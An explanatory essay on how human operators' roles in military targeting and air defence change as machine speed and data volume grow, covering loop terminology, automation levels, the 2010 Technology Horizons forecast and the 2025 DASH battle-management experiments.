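# Human operator roles as machine speed and data volume outgrow human limits in military decisions

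## What military operators decide, and how their involvement is described

Military operators run a force's sensors, weapons and command systems. They include the crew of a missile battery, the pilot of a remotely flown drone and the analyst who studies the drone's video. Computers have taken over much of the work they once did by hand, and many operators now give instructions to a machine, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. Engineers call this human supervisory control. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan define it as work in which the operator deals with the computer only intermittently, reading its feedback and sending it commands.

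Weapons have become faster, and sensors produce far more data than they used to. Military planners have argued for more than a decade that people cannot keep up, so operators should supervise machines or set limits for them beforehand instead of deciding each case. Whether speed and data volume justify that change depends on what operators decide now, which is easier to see in a particular attack than in a general description.

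### A strike on a missile launcher

US forces divide an attack on a fleeting target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the "kill chain" (The Lightning Press, *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*). The Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for joint targeting, *JP 3-60* (2018), lists each step's inputs and required outputs. Suppose a drone's camera picks up a truck that may be a mobile missile launcher.

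An analyst first decides whether the truck matters. It may be a target that calls for quick action, a target that can wait for a planned strike, or something that needs a longer look. If it is not a target, the analyst discards it or adds it to the list of things that forces must not attack. If it looks like a launcher, analysts point more sensors at it to confirm what it is and exactly where it is, and they estimate how long it will stay vulnerable. Sensor operators then keep it in view. If they lose it, the work of locating it usually starts again.

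Most of the deliberate judgement comes in the fourth step, "target". Operations staff check the launcher against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that state when a force may fire). They estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon, make sure no friendly forces are in the way, and send a recommendation to whoever has the authority to approve it. According to the manual, this can take a long time because there are so many requirements to satisfy. The order then goes to an aircrew, who must understand it and keep checking, up to and during the attack, that nothing has changed. Afterwards, analysts judge the damage and may recommend a second strike.

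The senior commander may never hear of this truck, but has already decided which kinds of target count as urgent, which come first, how much risk to civilians and friendly troops is acceptable, and which headquarters may approve an attack. For urgent targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise commanders to coordinate and decide as much as possible in advance. So even when people are involved at every step of a strike, part of the decision is made before anyone has seen the target.

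### A missile interception

When the target is an incoming missile, people make much more of the decision beforehand. The standard example is Patriot, the American surface-to-air missile system, which an older U.S. Army field manual describes as the service's first fully automated, software-driven air defence weapon. Its radar and computers detect, locate and track objects in the air automatically, and the crew sees the results as symbols on a screen. Intelligence analysts have no time to study individual tracks, so what they know about the enemy's missiles must already be in the software and the crew's training. Commanders have also set the rules of engagement in advance.

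The operator's role in Patriot depends on two settings. Either the system or the crew can identify objects, and engagement can be semi-automatic or automatic. In the semi-automatic mode an operator must approve a launch, while in the automatic mode the system launches unless the operator rejects its choice. Cummings and colleagues put the time for doing so at about 15 seconds, which they considered too short. Patriot's radar could show false targets when other batteries were operating nearby, and an operator did not have time both to resolve a doubtful track and to check by other means whether an aircraft was friendly. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. Cummings and colleagues attribute Patriot's record of such incidents at least partly to a poor understanding of what a human supervisor can do.

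After a launch, the crew still has to judge whether the missile hit and whether to fire again. The six steps are the same as for the truck, but here the operator only decides yes or no.

### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers, lawyers and campaigners use three labels for these differences. A person is *in the loop* when the system acts on a target only after that person approves the action. A person is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. People are *out of the loop* when nobody can approve or stop the system's individual actions. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a definition close to the first one, which Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, published in 2012. The same Patriot operator, at the same console, is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode.

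The labels therefore describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it with an "operator on the loop". Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop.

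People still make decisions about how a weapon is used when its operators are described as "out of the loop". The Harpy, an Israeli drone dating from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radars and destroys those it detects without human approval, but people choose where and when to launch it. These choices are examples of *pre-set limits*, which are bounds on targets, area, duration and number of engagements that people fix before they activate a system.

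The Centre for Military Ethics' *Principles into Practice* points out that many people who use the phrase "in the loop" never specify which loop they mean. A general who approves a list of fifty targets is in the loop for the list, but not for the last ten seconds of any one attack.

The bigger weakness is that a label describes only a person's position. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, which advocates a minimum delay before lethal action, imagines a naval officer whose screen shows an attack craft with a confidence score of 94 per cent. She has time to read the score, but not to ask what accounts for the other six per cent or whether the radio signal that the software matched to the vessel came from it. She approves, and the system logs her approval. The scene is invented, but it shows how an operator can fully meet the definition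 of "in the loop" while adding almost nothing to the decision.

An operator may lack time, information or the power to intervene. Even with plenty of time, an operator may lack information if the screen shows a false track and nothing on it gives cause for doubt. An operator with no data link to a drone lacks the power to intervene because he or she cannot call it back. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against retreating forces in Libya without such a link, and some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous there. The manufacturer disputes this and states that a human operator fully performs the drone's precision strikes.

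### Software that advises and weapons that act

People often apply the loop labels to two kinds of machine that should be considered separately. A *decision-support system* is software that sorts data or recommends targets or plans, but leaves the decision to a person. An *autonomous weapon system* selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes Ukraine's use of both decision-support and autonomous systems. Avengers, a decision-support system, analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People then validate the targets and decide where to use ammunition. Octopus is an interceptor drone designed to detect and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception.

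The distinction is clear in principle but can blur in practice. If analysts accept nearly every recommendation unread, the software is in effect choosing the targets, although a person makes every final decision. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. The US Defense Department sorts weapons into semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous ones, which Just Security matches only roughly to the loop terms. These categories are of limited help because it is unclear where software that proposes plans to a commander would belong.

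### How much the machine does

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long used a finer scale than "in or out of the loop". The aviation safety site SKYbrary argues that, for pilots and air traffic controllers, the question is which level of automation to use. The levels go back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The version that later researchers usually cite is paraphrased below.

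| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers many alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out that suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
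| 10 | Chooses and acts without regard to the person |

Patriot's two modes correspond to levels 5 and 6, which are next to each other on the scale. An operator who does nothing, whether distracted or undecided, prevents a launch at level 5 but permits one at level 6.

A single number can still be misleading, because a system may automate one part of a job heavily and another hardly at all. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four stages and gives each its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Avengers scores high on the first two stages and low on the last, while Octopus scores high on all four.

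More automation can reduce an operator's workload but make the problem harder to understand. Cummings and colleagues describe preliminary tests of software for assigning missiles to missions, in which military users found that a detailed display with little automation gave them too much work. A graphical display with a search algorithm reduced the work, but the users then felt that they could not see enough to understand the problem. Higher levels of automation also change the job itself. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

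### How people decide

Two models of human decision-making come up often in this debate. The first is the observe-orient-decide-act cycle, or OODA loop, of the US Air Force officer John Boyd. In its popular version, each side observes, interprets what it has observed, decides and acts, and the side that completes the cycle faster wins. People use this version to argue for automation because a computer completes the cycle faster than a person.

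Boyd's own version of the loop is more complicated. He had spoken for years of operating "inside" an opponent's loops, but he first defined the loop on paper in his last work, which he finished revising in January 1996, according to Slightly East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025). The diagram in Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* has feedback running from both decision and action back to observation. Orientation draws on experience, culture and new information, and a path labelled "implicit guidance and control" runs from it straight to action, bypassing decision. A well-trained crew can thus act quickly without stopping to weigh options. Deciding quickly also helps little if the crew's orientation is wrong, for instance if it mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile.

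The second model, *situation awareness*, concerns this understanding of what is going on. Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A Patriot operator perceives a fast track on the screen, understands that it is an aircraft returning to base, and projects that it will slow down and land. An operator who has only perceived the track can still press a button. Endsley names attention and working memory as the critical limits on situation awareness, and better sensors do not increase either. Situation awareness is also hard to measure. Cummings and colleagues report that researchers dispute how closely it tracks performance, and that questioning people during a task may disturb the task.

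### Too little time, too much material, too many machines

A person can lose effective control of a machine for three different reasons, and arguments about "human limits" often run them together.

The *decision window*, the time between the first usable warning and the last moment at which a decision can still take effect, may be shorter than any person needs to decide. Even if each recommendation leaves ample time for a decision, *review time*, the time a person spends checking one recommendation, adds up across many recommendations until the staff run out of hours. An operator can also supervise only so many machines before performance falls. This number, called *fan-out*, depends on how often the machines need attention and whether they need it at the same time.

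Ukraine's two systems show that extra staff can help when there is too much data to check, but not when a system must act faster than a person can. At 12,000 identifications a week, Avengers produces about one every 50 seconds, day and night. If a proper check takes five minutes, the week's output needs 1,000 hours of checking, or 25 analysts working forty hours each. A force with ten analysts has a serious problem, but it can solve it by training fifteen more, or by checking only the targets that it has the ammunition to strike. Those fifteen analysts would not help an Octopus unit where an interceptor must act within fractions of a second. The useful human decisions there are made beforehand, about where the interceptor may fly and what it may attack.

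An operator who directs many missiles at once needs a different remedy, either fewer missiles or missiles that need attention less often. In a 2004 simulation by Cummings and Guerlain, operators did significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether the tempo was high or low. The operators planned and supervised but did not fly the missiles manually.

Software that finds targets faster reduces the workload of the analysts who search video but overloads the officers who must approve strikes. Those officers may then rush each decision, even though the enemy has set no deadline and adding a few more officers would give them enough time.

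## The forecast that people will become the weakest part of military systems

The U.S. Air Force's *Technology Horizons* (2010) was a nine-month study of the research the service should fund over the next two decades. Werner Dahm, then the service's chief scientist, mainly recommended far more autonomy in nearly everything the Air Force does. His second finding was that "natural human capacities are becoming increasingly mismatched" to the data volumes and decision speeds that technology offers or demands. He accepted that people still did many tasks better than machines, but forecast that by 2030 they would have become "the weakest component in a wide array of systems and processes".

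In that sentence, "weakest" could mean slowest, most error-prone or most expensive, and "a wide array" leaves open which systems Dahm had in mind. The sentence is a forecast because it makes a claim about what people will have become by 2030, although Dahm insisted in the introduction that the study was neither a prediction nor a forecast. He meant it to assess what was technically achievable, and he warned that forecasts usually overestimate the pace of progress.

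Dahm was less cautious in person. In a talk that August, he acknowledged that people still had the advantage over machines, but said that by 2030 this was "absolutely not going to be the case anymore" (Mayer, 2010, *Chief Scientist describes future technology*). He also expected that by then it would be hard to tell where the person ended and the machine began.

Neither version was Air Force policy, since the study came with a notice that its conclusions were Dahm's own. The service's civilian head and its top general endorsed the study in a foreword to the 2011 reprint, but they called airmen "our most valuable asset" and presented automation as a way to make them more effective. The two descriptions are compatible, because the slowest part of a system can also be the part it most needs.

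Cost also shaped the finding. Dahm's covering letter begins with operating costs, and he identified manpower as a larger cost than energy or maintenance. He recommended autonomy and human augmentation partly because they would let the Air Force do the same work with fewer people. Hiring more people to relieve overloaded staff would have worked against that aim.

### Interfaces, filters, drugs and implants

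Dahm wrote that people would keep control of strike decisions "for the foreseeable future". He expected autonomy to grow fastest in other areas, above all cyber operations. For other systems he described "flexible autonomy", in which the user chooses how much control to hand over, from almost none to nearly all. An operator of such a system shifts between Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels as the situation requires.

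He proposed a separate solution for the volume of data. He called the sensors of 2010 "dumb" because they sent everything they recorded to the ground, where the Air Force needed enormous numbers of people to go through it. A smarter sensor would do some rough processing on board and transmit only the segments that might be of interest. Software on the ground could sort the material again before it reached the analysts, who would still do the same job but have less to review.

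The remaining remedy was to change the people. The U.S. Air Force study lists drugs or implants to improve memory, alertness, thinking, sight or hearing. It also lists genetic modification, and selecting recruits for particular jobs by their brainwave patterns or genetic markers. Dahm conceded that some of these methods might seem distasteful, but said adversaries might be entirely willing to use them. He thought early versions were possible within ten years.

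The benefit of augmentation depends on which human limit is causing the problem. A drug that keeps an analyst alert in the tenth hour of a shift may well improve the checking of video, and a clearer display can shorten each check. Neither helps much when a crew has only a few seconds to act. A healthy person needs about a fifth of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, and far longer to judge whether a track on a radar screen is a friendly aircraft. No plausible drug would let a person make that judgement at the speed of a computer. Screening only picks out people who are already good at the work, and only if the markers predict performance at the console. Consent is also harder to give freely when a superior officer is the one offering an implant.

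Cutting staff to save money can also cancel the benefit. Suppose a drug or a better screen lets each analyst check 25 per cent more material. If the service then cuts a fifth of its analysts, the rest will check only as much as the full staff did before, so the service saves money but does not reduce the backlog.

### A machine that nobody could certify

Dahm's other major finding was that the Air Force could not certify highly autonomous systems with the methods of 2010, which weighs against greater autonomy. Certification requires verification, which checks that engineers built a system to its specification, and validation, which checks that it does what its users need. A highly autonomous system might meet so many situations that testers can cover only an insignificant fraction of them.

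A system with only 50 inputs, each either on or off, has 2^50 possible combinations, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Testing them all at a million per second would take almost 36 years. With 60 inputs, it would take more than 36,000 years. A single frame from a drone's camera contains far more inputs than that. An adaptive system also changes its behaviour over time, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

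Engineers do not have to test every combination if they can prove general properties of the software or confine it to conditions they understand. But Dahm thought suitable methods for adaptive systems might take a decade or more to develop. Until then, he wrote, the Air Force could certify only systems with fairly low autonomy, although engineers already knew how to build much more autonomous ones.

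The study found that people cannot keep up with some machines, which is a reason to reduce the operator's part in decisions. But it also found that nobody can yet show that those machines are safe to leave alone. That gives planners a reason to keep an operator, provided that he or she can notice and stop a failure.

### From drone plans to "hyperwar"

Adams (2001) had discussed this worry nine years before Dahm's study, in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, published in the US Army War College's quarterly journal. By 2009 it had also appeared in Air Force planning. The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) planned drone development in stages, the last of which, from 2025 to 2047, included a "Path Toward Full Autonomy".

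The planners' reasoning was partly about speed. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes their expectation that drones acting "with limited or little human input will greatly shorten decision time". *AF UAS Flight Plan 2009-2047* (Mathewson, 2009), a set of slides by a colonel on the service's drone task force, made a broader case for drones, calling them compelling "where the human is a limitation to mission success". Besides slow decisions, that covers a pilot's fatigue, the space a pilot takes up and the risk of the pilot's death.

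Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics* describes a nearer future in which a pilot still controls the drones, directing several at once as they swarm an enemy force. Under the U.S. Air Force plan, crewed aircraft would remain available in case an enemy cut the drones' data links or political leaders were unwilling to permit autonomous strikes. The risk of losing a data link is a different argument for autonomy from Dahm's, because a drone that has lost its link needs to act alone even if its operator is quick, alert and has nothing else to do. A better radio link helps against jamming but doesn't make an operator decide faster.

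The U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) replaced the plan after less than five years, so the plan's date for full autonomy reflects what planners hoped for in 2009, not current policy.

John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, head of the artificial intelligence company SparkCognition, made the most sweeping forecast of this kind in 2017. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) reported on their article "On Hyperwar" in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. They used "hyperwar" to mean conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the observe-orient-decide-act loop, according to an extract in the magazine FORCE. Each cycle would then take almost no time.

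In this forecast, people give what Husain and Allen call "broad, high-level inputs". Machines plan, carry out the plan and adapt it, making thousands of individual decisions without further human approval. How much the operator decides depends on what counts as a broad input. An order to defend a port leaves nearly every decision to the machine. An order to intercept drones only over a particular stretch of water and only until six o'clock is also fairly broad, but it sets limits in advance, so the operator has already made several of the important decisions. A later section, "Ways to keep human judgement in fast decisions", examines such limits.

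Husain had a commercial interest in the subject, which is a reason to look for independent support for his claim. Writing later for NDU Press (2021), he described a more gradual change, towards a conflict so automated that it would "eventually" minimise human control over most decisions. Dahm addresses human limits by giving the operator better equipment, or perhaps an implant, but the operator still approves strikes. Husain and Allen instead have the person make an earlier, more general decision.

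### The argument step by step

These authors do not all argue in the same way, but their reasoning has a common shape:

1. Machines do particular military tasks faster or better than people.
2. A system can go no faster than its slowest part, which is now, or soon will be, the person.
3. Adversaries will not wait, and will remove human approval from their own systems.
4. The operator's role must therefore change, from deciding each case to supervising, setting limits or working with augmented abilities.

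The first step is hard to dispute if it is limited to particular tasks. A computer can track hundreds of objects at once. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists weapons that have for decades been able to select and engage targets, under defined conditions, without a person firing each shot. They include Patriot, the Navy's Aegis combat system, the Harpy drone and Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range. People were already too slow for these tasks long before 2010.

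The argument is weaker for decisions than for particular tasks. Software may be very good at finding and tracking the missile launcher in the previous section, but approving the strike also involves judging whether the attack serves the commander's purpose and whether the harm to civilians is acceptable. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* quotes the US Marine Corps manual *Warfighting*, in which a military decision is "not merely a mathematical computation" and also takes experience and creative ability. Johnson (2022) makes a related point about orientation, the stage of Boyd's loop where people make sense of what they have observed. Orientation draws on perception, emotion and rules of thumb, and Johnson thinks this matters most when a situation is complex and new.

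*Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?* (Herr, 2015) points out that analysts in the 1960s also expected human performance to matter much less in future combat. Their forecast was premature, which is another reason to be cautious about today's. Today's forecast could still be right, because the machines are different.

The best reply to these arguments is a 2026 article in War Room, a publication of the US Army War College. The article grants that people may have modest advantages in decision-making, but expects those advantages to disappear in a system that runs at machine speed. It predicts that people under that pressure will approve decisions in bundles, defer too much to the machine, change its settings without permission or even deceive others about what they are doing. If so, the software's judgement should be compared with that of an experienced officer at a console who has forty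 seconds to decide and nineteen more cases waiting, rather than an hour to think.

That is a serious objection to keeping a person in the loop in name only, but a weaker argument for letting the machine decide alone. The officer has forty seconds because somebody designed the work that way, and the objection could equally be a reason to redesign it.

### Why the slowest part may not be the problem

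The second step depends on the decision window. Suppose the launcher will stay where it is for 20 minutes after a drone first spots it. Analysts need 12 minutes to confirm what it is and a missile needs 5 to reach it, which leaves 3 minutes for the officer who approves the strike. If software cuts the analysts' part to 2 minutes, the officer has 13.

An officer who uses that time is by far the slowest part of the system, but the strike still arrives in time and the decision is likely to be better. Faster machines have left more time for human judgement. That time is lost only if the window also shrinks, or if commanders require all launchers to be hit within 10 minutes because the equipment allows it. That requirement would leave the officer with 3 minutes again.

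Sometimes a commander has good reason to use the saved time to act sooner, because the launcher may fire before it moves or leave early. Whether this is likely depends on how launchers behave, which intelligence officers can check, and not on how much faster a computer is than a person.

A person can also be the slowest part of a system without being the part that contributes least. Suppose software recommends 100 strikes, of which 90 are on valid targets and 10 are mistakes. An officer who checks them all stops 7 of the mistakes, but she wrongly rejects 5 valid targets and loses another 8 that drive off while she is checking. Her review reduces mistaken strikes from 10 to 3 and strikes on valid targets from 90 to 77.

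Because of her checking, the force missed 13 valid strikes and avoided 7 mistaken ones. Her checking is therefore worth having if a mistaken strike does more than about twice as much harm as a valid strike does good. The force might reasonably do without her if the mistaken targets were wooden decoys, but almost any commander would want her there, however slow she was, if they were buses or the force's own aircraft.

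The same calculation can also favor removing the officer. If she is rushed or trusts the software too much, she may stop only 1 mistake in 10 while still losing 13 valid strikes. For keeping her to be worthwhile, a mistaken strike would then have to be more than 13 times as harmful as a valid one is useful. The decision depends on how many errors she catches and how much harm each would have done. A comparison of speeds measures neither, so Dahm's word "weakest" is a poor guide to which component a designer should remove.

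The American Security Project's *Hyperwar* contains a popular form of the speed argument, that whoever reaches the best decisions first will win. But a force that gains ten minutes by dropping its checks may decide first and make a worse decision. Whether it wins then depends on how much the speed helps and how much the worse decision hurts.

### Whether adversaries will remove human approval

The third step matters most to the argument because it makes the other choices look untenable, but it is also the least supported. Dahm wrote that potential adversaries "may be willing" to field highly autonomous systems without certifying them, and might gain an advantage by doing so. That possibility is sensible to plan for, but the claim that "adversaries will not wait" presents it as a fact. Justifying that claim would take evidence of foreign governments' orders, training or conduct in war.

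Dahm's own finding about certification is also a reason to doubt the supposed advantage. An autonomous system that American engineers cannot test properly is no easier to test in another country. An adversary that fields it anyway saves years of work but gets a weapon that may attack its own troops, chase decoys or stop working when the weather changes. Some governments may accept those losses, particularly in a war they think they are losing, but they gain an advantage only if the time saved is worth more than the errors.

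The effect of faster enemy decisions also depends on where in the fight the enemy saves time. A missile flies at the same speed whether a computer or a general ordered its launch, so the crew defending against it has the same few seconds to respond. The enemy's procedure matters a great deal when both sides keep reacting to each other, as in a cyber attack or a fight between groups of drones. In those cases, a side that waits for approval after every move may find that each response is out of date before it can be used.

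Adversaries can reason the same way. Dahm recommended autonomy partly because it would give the U.S. Air Force a time advantage over adversaries limited to human speeds of planning and decision. A planner in Moscow or Beijing who read that passage could reasonably conclude that the Americans would not wait. Each side can then remove human approval because it expects the other to, and later cite the other's actions as proof that it was right. The danger is real even if the arms race begins with a mistake, because the race still produces weapons. But a government's decisions about its own operators also affect how its adversaries behave, which the simple version of the third step leaves out.

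### More staff, better filters or a slower pace

Suppose that all three premises are true. The operator's role still doesn't have to change in the way that the fourth step proposes, at least where the difficulty is volume. The number of people needed to review a machine's recommendations is roughly:

reviewers = recommendations per hour × share that a person must check × hours per check

With 120 recommendations an hour, each needing a five-minute check, a headquarters needs 10 people working without a break, and more in practice because recommendations arrive in bunches. If it has only 5, it could remove human approval, but the formula gives other options. The headquarters can add 5 reviewers or filter the recommendations so that people check only half of them. It can cut each check to two and a half minutes by giving its staff better displays or some of Dahm's augmentation. It can also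 slow the operation to 60 recommendations an hour.

Each of these has drawbacks. Trained staff cost money and take time to prepare. A filter makes its own mistakes, which are hard to notice because no one sees what it has thrown away. A shorter check may be a worse one, so a commander needs to know whether the new display helps people understand a target or only helps them click sooner.

Military planners find a slower pace the hardest remedy to accept, since they usually treat speed as an advantage in itself. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* argues that decades of automation in pursuit of speed and efficiency have made the country less resilient, and that this was a choice rooted in a particular philosophy of war in the US military. Whether or not that history is right, many attacks can be slowed down. A force working through a list of bridges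 and depots sets its own pace and can often take another day without losing much, though any delay is dangerous when troops are under fire.

None of this helps an operator who has two seconds to stop an incoming missile. Unless better sensors can give an earlier warning, a person has to make the decision before the attack, as with Octopus. In this case the fourth step is correct, and it follows from the missile's speed and the radar's range, without a forecast about 2030 or a theory about adversaries. This conclusion is much narrower than the one Husain and Allen drew for "the vast majority" of the processes of war.

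### The 2030 date, seen from 2026

Four years before Dahm's date, general measures of artificial intelligence give some support to the direction of his forecast. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about three and a half minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what METR's current tasks can measure reliably.

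A second measure shows how much a model's performance depends on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported in September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working material.

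These are not military tests, and no opponent jams the model's sensors or disguises a civilian vehicle as a missile launcher. METR's main figure also describes tasks at which the model succeeds half the time, a rate that no air defence commander would accept for identifying aircraft. More basically, both measure what a machine can do by itself. Dahm's claim was about people as components of a larger system, so testing it requires running the same system with and without the person and comparing the results.

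The certification problem has also been hard to solve. Dahm thought it reasonable to expect research to produce suitable methods within about ten years. In 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation was still calling for systems to be certified before the Pentagon awards a contract, so that the military and Congress would know where a system can be trusted and under what conditions it is most likely to fail. This is an advocacy group's demand, not a survey of the engineering, but it suggests that some contracts are still awarded without that knowledge.

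Better evidence on Dahm's claim comes from trials, such as the Air Force's DASH experiments on battle planning, that give software and military staff the same problem.

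## Tests that compare machines with human planners and pilots

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas under the name Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each time, software developers had two weeks or less to build decision-support tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force then compared the performance of crews working without the software with that of the software itself or of crews using it.

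Nearly all the figures come from the Air Force's press office and from officers who ran or oversaw the experiments. These officers had strong reasons to want good results, though some were frank about what went wrong.

### DASH 1: what to do about a target

The first sprint, in April 2025, tested a function that the Air Force calls "perceive actionable entity", in which a battle manager works out which actions are possible, permitted and worth taking in response to a tank, a damaged ship or a stranded crew. Four company teams and one team of military programmers worked with American and Canadian battle managers. The battle managers first fought a simulated battle with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software.

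Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, quotes the results from Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the programme. Crews with software took, on average, a seventh as long to decide as crews without it. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people working alone and generated three times as many valid solutions, while its errors were "on par with human error".

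Only the sevenfold gain in speed clearly measures people and software working together. The other figures count solutions the software produced, which someone must still read before making a decision. The order of the runs also favoured the software, because the crews had already practised on one battle before they used it. Practice is unlikely to explain all of the sevenfold gain, but it may explain part of it. The Air Force could have checked by having half the crews start with the software.

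A short summary by the Royal Australian Air Force describes "the latest experiment" in the series without identifying the sprint. It reports twice as many problems addressed and three times as many solutions, which are the DASH 1 figures. Its wording closely follows Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, which credits the tools with doubling the number of problems people could address. Cannon had said that the software responded to the problems, which is a weaker claim about teamwork.

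### DASH 2: fast plans, some of them wrong

In July 2025, six company teams and one military team built tools to "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon system for an already identified target. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that a single task might require finding weapons on two aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence and a data link (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, 2025). Another battle manager said the process took about ten minutes without the software.

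According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, generated 30 times more options than crews working alone, and was about as accurate. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent five seconds on each solution would need 25 minutes per problem. The tools ranked their suggestions and the crew looked at the top of the list, so the crew's decisions depended heavily on whether the ranking was right.

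Officials gave different figures for how much faster the software was. Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over the programme, told DefenseScoop that it made recommendations sixteen times faster. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that people took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. By Claude's figures, the software was about 120 times faster overall and 400 times faster per plan. The two officials were probably measuring different things.

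Claude also said that some of the machine's plans would not have worked. These plans came from DASH 2, the same test in which software matched human accuracy. His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that proposed an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. He attributed such errors to the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the checks, and expected later versions to do better. Ohlund said that about 70 per cent of the recommendations from one company's tool were valid, and that fixing one algorithm would have raised this to more than 90.

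The two descriptions are compatible because the crews made mistakes too. The operator's role depends on whether people and software make the *same* mistakes. Suppose each gets 20 plans in 100 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, and people check plans about as reliably as they write them, the checker catches 16 of the software's 20 errors and misses 4. If both go wrong on the same difficult problems, the checker may miss all 20. The Air Force has published only the error rate, which could be equal for people and software in either case.

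Checking also uses up some of the time the software saves. If an officer needs five minutes to check its first choice, the whole job takes a little over five minutes instead of 16, about three times faster. If she spends two minutes on each of the ten plans, checking alone takes 20 minutes, longer than the whole job took before. The errors Claude described were subtle, and Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors take more expertise to correct. One participant, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' weapons and sensors, which the scenario included. He thought such software was needed for this reason, since it suggested options he would not have thought of. He may be right, but he is also least able to check those suggestions.

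Major General Luke Cropsey, who was responsible for buying the Air Force's command systems, was more cautious in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. He wanted to start with narrow uses of AI, where experienced staff still have a good idea of what the answer should look like.

### DASH 3: 97 per cent against 48

In the third sprint, in September 2025, six company teams and a military team built tools to write complete courses of action, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on the same kind of problem. Some tasks were ordinary for an air force, such as planning an airstrike or redirecting aircraft whose base had been damaged. Others involved investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

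*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were valid. The organisers watched for hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output) and reported none.

Here "valid" means roughly that a plan could work within limits such as the available fuel and aircraft, not that it was a good plan. Two plans can both be valid even if one loses twice as many aircraft as the other.

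One of the operators, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's output as "about 80% solutions". She meant that those plans were a good start but still needed work, so her remark doesn't contradict the 97 per cent.

Ohlund described several of the test's limits in a later interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately given the operators problems that fell outside their normal training and involved several services, and had allowed them an hour to work under pressure. Most of the operators knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. But inexperience can't fully explain the operators' results, because Ohlund told SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that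 the group also included senior people.

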